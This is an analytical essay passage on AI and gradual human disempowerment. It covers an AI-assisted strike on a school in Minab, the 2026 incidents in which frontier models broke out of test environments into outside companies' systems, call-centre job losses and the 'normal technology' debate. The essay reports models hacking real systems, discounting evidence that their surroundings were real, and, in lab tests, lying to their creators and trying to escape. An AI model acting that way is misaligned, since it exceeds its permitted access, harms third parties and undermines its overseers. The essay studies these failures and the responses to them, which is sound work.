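Separate evidence suggests that oversight was weakening, but less of it concerns Minab. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence and make sure the targets are legitimate. Military officials warn of overreliance on the software and have a phrase for it, "The computer said to do this", according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. In that report, Probasco said the military was underinvesting in safeguards to make people examine AI recommendations critically. Experiments on automation bias give good reason to expect this kind of deference, but they don't show that it happened on 28 February.

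EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that connects the two explanations, which is that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The site could have been on the old list for years and still have reached the reviewers as a new recommendation. They might then have taken Maven's output as confirmation of the list, when the software was only repeating it. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. He may well be right, but that doesn't show whether the person had what they needed to decide differently.

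On the public evidence, the reviewers lacked a crucial piece of information, and that alone made their approval nominal. But reviewers working from the same list without any AI would have lacked it too. To show that Maven made oversight worse, investigators would need to establish how the site entered the first day's plan, how long someone spent reviewing it and how often reviewers rejected the software's suggestions. The unpublished findings may contain some of this information.

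Faster targeting can do harm even if the software makes no new mistakes. Suppose one entry in 200 on a target list is out of date. A force that strikes 50 targets a day would hit a wrong site about every four days, so it would have time to discover the first mistake and recheck the list before hitting a fifth wrong site around day 20. At 1,000 strikes a day, it would hit all five on the first day. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor he thinks civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies what militaries already do.

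### The military's case

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said in March that AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". This is a serious argument in war. A commander who takes a day to find a mobile missile launcher may lose the chance to hit it before it fires, and a tired analyst with 40 hours of video to watch will miss things that software catches.

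The Minab strike partly supports this case. A person had noticed the school, but the military failed to get the note to the people who needed it. Software that searches every intelligence database and flags contradictions could have brought it to them in seconds. Better use of AI might have saved the children if someone had asked for a tool that searches for reasons not to strike. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them". Palantir may now see a market for these features, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a new focus on civilian protection.

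Faster targeting also does not ensure that the strikes achieve anything. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that Centcom had mostly run out of designated targets in Iran, but the war was still going on in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. Paul Christiano's worry about measurement applies here, because a military can count targets far more easily than it can measure progress towards peace.

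### What happened to the nine years

The Pentagon had time to prepare. Seven years passed between Google's withdrawal and the last full year before the war, and almost seven between the analyst's note and the missile strike. Linking one database to another did not require a breakthrough in AI safety. The military spent those years making Maven faster and expanding its uses, while the main policy on human judgment grew longer and added procedures but set no major new limits.

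Some parts of the transition were faster than others. According to Defense One (2026), a Defense Department programmer said that use of a Claude-based system had grown over the year before the war, so at least some of the people checking its output had little experience with it. Years of supervising software that labels lorries may not prepare people well to supervise software that ranks targets.

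Suppliers' own limits haven't stopped the process either. In early 2026, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented. Hours before the first strikes, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's model Claude, though removing it would take months. By June, government lawyers were telling a court that the military had used Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's company, in Maven against Iran, as Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports. Anthropic's stricter rules mostly sent the business elsewhere, as the New York Stock Exchange's did in 2010.

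Delegation is likely to go further. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth proposed the command in October and that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

### A loss that is hard to define or detect

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, apply the gradual disempowerment argument to armed forces. Military leaders compare human operators with systems that are faster and perhaps cheaper, and may come to see refusing to adopt them as irresponsible. As the systems take on more, operations become too complex for people to oversee. Fujimoto and Benz also say researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even within the military. Without one, small losses of control might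 go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. They suggest that time-series forecasting, or studies that follow an organisation over many years, might reveal the trend early.

Maven would suit such a study. If the military had recorded the minutes of review per target and the share of recommendations that officers rejected each year since 2017, those records would help show whether human judgment was shrinking. As with benefits officers, though, fewer rejections could also mean that the software had improved.

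Fujimoto and Benz illustrate the importance of human judgment with a case from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and declared a false alarm instead of following procedure. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether military AI can leave room for that kind of disobedience, and whether anyone should build systems that can't. The officers who approved the first day's targets in Iran had a thousand to consider, far more than the five reported missiles Petrov had to assess.

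They propose that each state insist that its rivals keep people in control of their weapons. A state can distrust an enemy's officers and still prefer them to a machine that pursues military goals without compassion. But compliance would be hard to check. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked identical. There is no equivalent test for AI, and an inspector who watched an officer approve a strike would find it hard to tell whether the officer had judged the target or approved the strike without doing so.

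## The AI incidents of 2026 and the decline of call-centre work: which losses prompt a response?

Societies often tighten their rules only after something has visibly gone wrong, as American regulators did after the market crash of 2010. Many people who worry about AI therefore put some hope in a warning event, a harmful or alarming incident that could prompt a society to act without being a catastrophe. A slow transition might prevent such shocks, because a loss spread over twenty years may never make the news. But it would also give AI systems more years to fail while people could still respond.

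Two recent developments allow a rough test of which losses prompt a response. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI models had broken into real outside systems, and within weeks a leading developer paused part of its training. Call-centre employment had been falling for most of three years, after more than a decade of growth, and few people outside the industry paid attention.

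### What a warning event needs

Researchers who want to halt the development of more capable AI have listed the conditions an incident must meet to prompt an effective response. It has to happen early enough for people to prevent something worse. It should be visceral, and sudden enough that people experience it as a single moment. It has to surprise them enough to make them doubt what they believed. They must see AI as the cause, and they must turn against further AI development instead of calling for more of it. It also helps if someone already has a workable policy, because a crisis leaves little time to write one.

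An incident can meet most of these conditions and still fail to prompt a response. A pandemic that AI helped cause would be visceral and sudden, but scientists might need years to show AI's role, and governments would probably use more AI to fight it. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and nobody has yet confirmed whether the attackers used AI.

The list is a set of reasonable judgements that no one has tested against a large number of past crises. It counts a response as a success only if it restrains AI development. Someone who mainly wanted hospitals and power grids to be harder to attack would score the same incidents differently. However success is defined, though, the list gives little reason to expect a response to a gradual loss of influence, because such a loss is not sudden and people can blame each part of it on something other than AI.

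### The case against waiting for one

Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* compares the hope for a warning event to French defence policy in the 1930s. France took the threat from Germany seriously, but it prepared for the previous war. It finished the Maginot Line of border fortifications in 1938, and two years later German forces went around it through the Ardennes.

Leicht doubts that the right warning will ever come. Near misses rarely make national headlines, so if AI disasters become more likely without becoming more frequent at first, voters will see no change. Job losses may not make headlines either, because Leicht expects consulting and software firms to hire slightly fewer people each year, without visibly emptying towns. When AI contributes to a large disaster, investigators may establish its role only after politicians have turned to other issues.

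The first event to get wide attention could also prompt the wrong response. A scandal over faked videos, for instance, might lead to rules for online platforms that do nothing about more powerful systems. By the time a more relevant disaster came, parties would already have taken positions and laws would be in place. Leicht recommends getting better at tracing harm to AI and building alliances with groups such as unions, which governments will consult when jobs disappear.

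*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing for a halt to work on superintelligence, is more pessimistic. People used to think that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the response, according to the page, was "a collective shrug". People could always explain the behaviour away, because it was rare or the test was contrived. When a later model tries a little harder, people treat it as old news. The page also points out that the COVID pandemic did not lead governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses, although many experts thought a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic.

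These arguments date from before the summer of 2026, and most of the AI behaviour that people had dismissed took place inside laboratories, where no outsider had reason to complain.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had loosened their safeguards to test their hacking abilities. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the incident prompted fresh calls for curbs on AI. OpenAI called it "unprecedented" and promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Experts described it as a wake-up call (Nolan, *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging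 Face*, 2026).

Other developers then found similar cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three that the company reported on 30 July. A configuration error in an outside contractor's test environment had let Claude models reach the internet. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

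By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case of its own. In all four, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, much as aviation authorities investigate a crash. The agreement initially covers eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

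The incidents meet some of the listed conditions. They were easy to attribute, since the developers themselves announced that their models were responsible. They were also sudden, and they surprised people who had expected test environments to contain the models. But they were hardly visceral, because no one lost power or water and most people had probably never used the systems involved. Leicht's point about near misses doesn't quite apply, because the models did enter other companies' systems, even though the damage was limited.

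### What the incidents changed

OpenAI responded to the July incident by immediately stopping its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored this work case by case. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a larger step. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. New monitoring required extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of that used by the activity it monitored.

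OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Crossing it would have been a problem even if no model had ever left a test environment.

Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, but only days before OpenAI's announcement the company argued that its safeguards were strong enough to make a slowdown unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Since OpenAI paused after similar incidents and Anthropic did not, the break-ins alone were apparently not enough to prompt a pause. OpenAI probably paused because it was also concerned about Astra or about gaps in its own monitoring.

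The second pause is easier to trace to an incident. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes address the failure that caused the pause, and they were in place within about two months.

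OpenAI also changed its position on regulation. On 9 September its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four Californian bills, including one on independent assessment of AI risks. OpenAI had previously declined to support some of these bills. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, attributes the change to a recent jump in capabilities, not to the break-ins. But one of his proposals closely fits the July incident. If a company's model gets past another organisation's security during a test and reaches its protected data or systems, the company would have to tell that organisation promptly. The incidents seem to have influenced the content of OpenAI's proposals more than its decision to call for regulation.

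The federal government responded on 29 September, ten weeks after the first disclosure, when President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord formalises self-regulation as Washington's answer to the run of safety failures. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. They also said they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which seems to respond to the summer's incidents.

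Trump had other reasons to act. In a poll from 17 to 20 September, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that many communities were fighting new data centres and that midterm elections were five weeks away. The incidents probably explain why the accord came when it did and why it mentions hacking, but they don't explain why it was voluntary. A voluntary accord suited both the companies and a president who had promised not to "stifle" the technology.

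Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. The first deadline is 163 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Even at the slower pace METR measured up to early 2025, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete would grow by about 70 percent in that time.

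Warnings from a company's own staff may also have less effect than a public embarrassment. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first break-in. Much the same happened with Robodebt, where lawyers raised the central problem before the scheme began.

### A slow loss in call centres

In October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. Spread evenly over the period, it comes to one or two jobs a month in a workforce of a thousand. A call centre could shrink that fast without dismissing anyone, by leaving some vacancies unfilled.

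Revelio also found that, in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found others in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Many of these jobs involve answering questions and handling documents, so chatbots may affect them too. A former agent who takes a lower-paid office job doesn't appear in the unemployment figures, though she has less money to spend and perhaps less bargaining power. Her situation is closer to relative disempowerment than to most people's idea of a crisis.

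The evidence that AI caused the decline is weak. Companies in rich countries were moving call-centre work abroad long before chatbots could hold a conversation, so the decline may only coincide with the spread of AI. Some of that work goes to the Philippines, where contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association, cited in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026).

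That figure is compatible with Revelio's, since employment can grow in Manila while the world total falls. It covers only one country and includes firms that do work other than answering calls, and an industry association has a reason to present its industry as healthy. But the figure makes the loss harder to see. A politician who wanted to warn about the loss would have to explain why the same industry was hiring elsewhere.

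Politicians have responded a little. In July 2025 the American senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, with backing from the Communications Workers of America, a union. The bill would require companies to disclose their use of AI in customer service and let callers ask for an agent in the United States. Much of it addresses an older worry about jobs moving abroad. Its introduction does not commit Congress to act, and the bill would give callers a choice but give workers no new say over automation. The union's backing supports Leicht's expectation that unions and their allies will lead on job losses, with little involvement from AI safety researchers.

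### Does a slow harm go unanswered?

The break-ins prompted training pauses and a presidential accord, while the decline in call-centre work prompted a bill. The two cases differ in much more than speed, so they don't show that only sudden harms get a response. OpenAI could fix its test environments by itself, and its business was at risk if it didn't. No single company can restore the world's call-centre jobs, and companies that cut staff save money by doing so. The cause of the break-ins was also undisputed. If OpenAI had discovered that its models had been slowly gaining access to outside systems over three years, it would probably still have cut off that access.

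Sudden and terrible events can also change little. The missile strike on the school in Minab was far more visceral than the break-ins, yet nearly nine months later the Pentagon had still not published its findings, and Trump had ordered the Pentagon to remove barriers to deploying autonomous weapons. Officials and reporters mostly blamed outdated intelligence, the country was at war, and the organisation under investigation held the evidence. Who controls the evidence and who has the power to act on it may matter as much as how sudden the harm is.

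Slow harms have often met resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh for leaving this out. In both, one loss leads to another, but nobody resists. Jedlička thinks this makes people into onlookers, when they have often organised in response to new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI, well before AI had replaced many of its members.

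Jedlička argues from the premise that people react to what they think is happening, even when they are wrong. A false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers may turn against AI because they blame it for layoffs that had other causes. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations about advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives. Predicting disempowerment could then frighten people into preventing it.

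Employees of AI companies, and firms that rely on those companies' products, would have reasons to defend the technology. Jedlička imagines them forming a bloc against people who have lost work or autonomy. Responses would also differ by country. European states with strong worker protections might absorb the shock of lost jobs, while the Chinese government might control both the technology and what people hear about it.

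The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that mostly drifts, and the checks that ended Robodebt show that people can correct a bad system without a dramatic event. But conflict is different from correction, and the machine-breakers lost. Jedlička grants that their direct effect was often short-lived and that an uprising can strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, also expects protest and thinks governments will respond by restricting civil liberties. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether people will resist than about whether they will still have enough leverage to win. The writers had that leverage in 2023 because studios still needed people to write scripts.

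Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time and then end in sudden unrest that almost no one saw coming. People often hide their discontent until they see others act on theirs, which is why revolutions tend to surprise even those who take part. A decade of automation without unrest would therefore be poor evidence that people had accepted it or that their eventual response would come in time.

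### When visible crises crowd out slow ones

A society might also respond to sudden harms and neglect slow ones. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that systems designed to attract attention push governments to focus on whatever is most intense at the moment. Each crisis takes money and skilled staff from prevention. People who can spot distant risks leave because emergencies keep interrupting their work. Officials then delegate more to AI because their own departments can no longer cope, and the departments lose still more skill.

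Sahoo puts the loss of skill into an equation. If C is an institution's capacity to question AI recommendations and D is the share of decisions it delegates, then from one year to the next

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

where U is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 if people exercise it. An institution that delegates everything and never uses its own judgement loses 17 percent of its capacity a year, and half of it in less than four years. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach a point where recovery is no longer feasible after about 15 to 20 years. Formal ways to contest decisions delay this by several years but don't prevent it.

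These dates depend almost entirely on the two assumed rates. The point of no return comes in 40 or 50 years when Sahoo lowers both rates, and in 8 to 12 when he raises them. He takes the rates from studies of outsourcing, skill loss and organisations losing knowledge, none of which involved a government run with advanced AI. Sahoo also cites American budget data as support, but the figures are inconsistent. He puts preventive spending in 2007 at $150 billion and also at about 86 percent of all federal spending, but the government spent around $2.7 trillion that year, so $150 billion would be about 6 percent.

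Even without the simulation, it is still plausible that visible problems crowd out slow ones. In the autumn of 2026, the White House spent its effort on AI models that hack, and the accord's main terms concern controls and audits, not jobs or the public's say over automation. This is consistent with crowding out, but equally consistent with a government that would have ignored call-centre workers anyway. Sahoo proposes giving prevention a protected budget that could not be spent on emergencies. This would help under either explanation, provided someone identified the slow loss as something to prevent.

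### More warnings, but mostly of accidents

If AI capability grows slowly, societies will probably see more incidents before they lose the ability to respond. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are two serious incidents a year and each has a one-in-ten chance of prompting an effective response. The chance that at least one does so is 47 percent (1 − 0.9⁶) over a three-year transition and 99 percent over twenty years.

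The advantage of a slow transition almost disappears if people grow used to incidents. If each incident is only 70 percent as likely as the previous one to prompt an effective response, the chance of an effective response is 26 percent over three years and 29 percent over twenty, even though the longer period has 34 more incidents.

Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The website If Anyone Builds It expects people to become bored, and Leicht thinks the first shock will matter most. OpenAI's two pauses are weak evidence for the opposite, since the second covered the evaluation of its most capable models as well as their training. Another advantage of a slow transition is that it leaves more time for investigations. If investigators need three years to establish that AI caused a disaster, their report would come too late in a two-year transition but could still matter in a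 twenty-year one.

More warnings will help only with the dangers they reveal. If a model breaks into a company, that shows its developer failed to contain it, and engineers can respond with better isolation and monitoring. The break-in doesn't show whether officials can still run a benefits office without software, or whether workers can still win a strike. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its developer wanted, perhaps without any alarming incidents. Better isolation and monitoring could even speed it up, because organisations will delegate more readily to systems they believe are safe.

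In the accord, the companies promised to work with independent auditors who will assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times. Trump launched America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services, on the morning of the day he signed the accord. Under the accord's wording, an auditor could confirm that America.gov works as intended without asking whether the agencies behind it still employ people who could do the work if it failed.

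## AI as normal technology: the view that adoption will be slow and people will stay in charge

Some researchers think laws, liability and habit already slow AI down, so society doesn't need an alarming incident to do it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made an influential case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool people can keep control of, its largest effects will take decades, and society can manage it without drastic measures. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be a major one. If they are right, the transition will be slow even without the deliberate delay that *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes, and people will stay in charge while it happens.

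### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference use programming as an example. A large language model is a method, and an AI code editor is a product. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with the editor. Adaptation comes last, and might bring software tailored to each user. Every stage takes time, so a sudden jump in methods need not cause a sudden change in society.

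Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether they will reoffend or mistreat a child, to make decisions about them. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. A tool from Epic, a medical records company, seemed good at predicting sepsis in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the condition. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours, because it could lose millions of practice games without hurting anyone.

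Organisations also slow adoption, because much of what their staff know is not written down. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect each industry, and sometimes each firm, to learn by trial and error how to use AI. Regulators add further delay by requiring evidence before they approve a medical device or a high-risk system.

This is good evidence that advanced AI spreads slowly through important work, but not that people are slow to delegate decisions to machines. Australia's Robodebt scheme showed that governments can hand decisions that ruin lives to automated systems that use methods statisticians knew fifty years ago.

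### Forty years of electrification

The essay's main historical comparison comes from the economist Paul David's study of electric power. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from installing electric power until they also rebuilt their factories around the logic of the production line and changed how they organised, hired and trained their workers. Those workers ended up with more autonomy than before.

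The comparison with electrification supports a slow timetable, but it is weaker evidence that people will stay in control. Electric motors replaced steam engines, and the new factories still needed people's judgement, which AI is meant to supply. Factories also took decades to adopt electricity but still ended up unable to run without it. Someone who fears gradual disempowerment could accept this history and expect people to become dependent on AI in the same way.

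Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a slow transition gives people many chances to intervene. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and harms come from deploying AI, not developing it, so companies, voters and regulators can shape each use. They add that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to it, so that AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

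### Would checking AI keep people influential?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will spend a growing share of their work telling AI systems what to do, monitoring them and stepping in when they fail. Factory work has already changed in a similar way, from manual labour to supervising machines. They quote the sociologist Karen Levy on lorry drivers, who keep refrigerated food at the right temperature, inspect their vehicles twice a day and deal with customers and paperwork. Levy expects these tasks to be much harder to automate than motorway driving.

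Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-outs, tight limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can undo. They do not want a person to approve every decision because they expect, as Hendrycks does, that people would approve decisions without checking them or that the arrangement would lose out to a less safe competitor. American regulators made share trading safer after 2010 with tools like the ones they recommend, including the circuit breakers that the essay cites.

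These controls could work well and still leave most people with less influence. Suppose a planning department replaces 100 officers with software and five auditors, who recheck a random sample of decisions and can switch the software off. The five may control the software better than 100 officers with six minutes per case would. But the other 95 have lost the influence that came from doing work the council needed. The auditors have little bargaining power either, because the software would keep approving applications if they went on strike. A law that halted the software whenever nobody was checking it would give them some of that power back.

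Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will move to work that is not yet automated. Once machines can do a task, its price falls, and human effort becomes valuable elsewhere. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, has heard no reason why AI could not do anything a person can, "including manage other AIs". Developers could pay people to record themselves doing a job and train the next model on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of promising controls includes AI judges that assess proposed actions and simple AI systems that oversee more capable ones. Those tools would automate part of the checking that is supposed to keep people employed.

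Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more confident that organisations will keep needing people. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that even artificial general intelligence gives no reason to expect a "truly post-human bureaucracy". But a bureaucracy could have few people left in it without being truly post-human.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to keep people in control because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads, Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. The essay contrasts this with social media, where competition pushed companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and researchers still disagree about how much harm those algorithms do. A gradual loss of influence is much more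 like the social media case, because there is no obvious accident like a car crash. The essay also excludes military AI, where rivalry is strongest.

### What the essay expects to go wrong

*AI as Normal Technology* expects AI to worsen inequality, concentrate power, weaken the free press, make mass surveillance easier and destroy many jobs in particular occupations. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, these systemic risks matter far more than an AI catastrophe, because they arise when people and organisations use AI to pursue their own interests. It compares its concern with Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but says that her account still depends heavily on attackers, whereas its own "is simply about the current path of capitalism".

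That is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since neither account requires a machine to rebel. But Narayanan and Kapoor think such harms are "unlikely to be existential". They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, because it brought harsh working conditions and inequality but also the political movements that fought them. Those movements had leverage because factories needed workers, so the precedent is weaker if AI reduces that need.

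The essay also stops before the stage that worries its critics most. It describes a world with AI far more advanced than in 2025, and says of what follows, "We do not know." The forum essay *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* takes Narayanan's comments to mean that AI could, within a few decades, substitute for people in much of what they do, and it calls "normal" the wrong word for that.

### When AI does the work of fitting in

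Some barriers to diffusion are tasks that AI might do itself. The 2025 guide mentions engineers whom OpenAI sends to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit AI into their business. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, could take over some of this work. For a council, it might read old files, write software to connect databases and draft new procedures for staff.

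AI agents are getting better at long tasks. In May 2026 Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. In their newsletter, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google also hadn't released the code or the logs, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the agents had copied. But the five writers accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

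Reliability may hold agents back for longer than ability does. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95 percent of the time completes all ten only about 60 percent of the time. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported that Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper that treats reliability as separate from accuracy because reliability lags behind.

A company can also deepen people's use of AI without waiting for their habits to change. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a sign of slow diffusion, but they also report that use rose dramatically after OpenAI changed the default so that GPT-5 chose the model automatically.

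Legal and professional barriers should last longer, since a better model can't repeal a law, but people can still remove them. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI in 2026, and President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove barriers to autonomous weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor would like to lower some barriers themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI, and ask how regulators could make drug testing faster. They agree that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. That position is reasonable, but it means they would not always defend the slowness they predict. Anyone who relies on these barriers to protect human influence has to say which ones should stay.

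### Users, hours and decisions

The number of users is a poor measure of how much people rely on AI. The essay cites research by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. But AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. The researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that work was about 25 percent more productive during those hours. These figures are more than two years old and are a weak guide to agents that can now work alone for hours.

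Measures of use can also mix trivial tasks with serious ones. Most American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

Hours of use are a better measure of adoption than the number of users, but neither shows how much people delegate to AI. In a hypothetical council, all 20 planning officers spend an hour a day polishing letters with a chatbot but still make every decision themselves. In a neighbouring council, an agent makes decisions overnight, one officer spends ten minutes a day signing them off, and the other 19 no longer handle applications. The second council would report one user and very few hours, although software makes nearly all its planning decisions. As agents become more independent, people may spend less time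 with AI while delegating more to it.

The economic evidence from 2026 mostly fits the slow view. According to a reply by Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Derek Thompson found average growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising pay and employment even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* in May. In September, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*. Naam found that the length of real tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends implied.

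These employment figures don't show that people are still in charge. A planning officer who approves software's decisions without reading them appears in the figures as employed, just like one who studies each case. The call-centre decline also shows that some occupations can shrink while the national figures look healthy.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor expect capable AI to become widely available, so they want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means restricting who can obtain powerful AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would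 have to keep getting harsher to remain effective.

Kapoor and Narayanan take computer security as their model. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and fixed it faster, and governments did not ration computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still badly defended. They also note that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption may therefore protect accountants' jobs for years without protecting hospitals from hackers.

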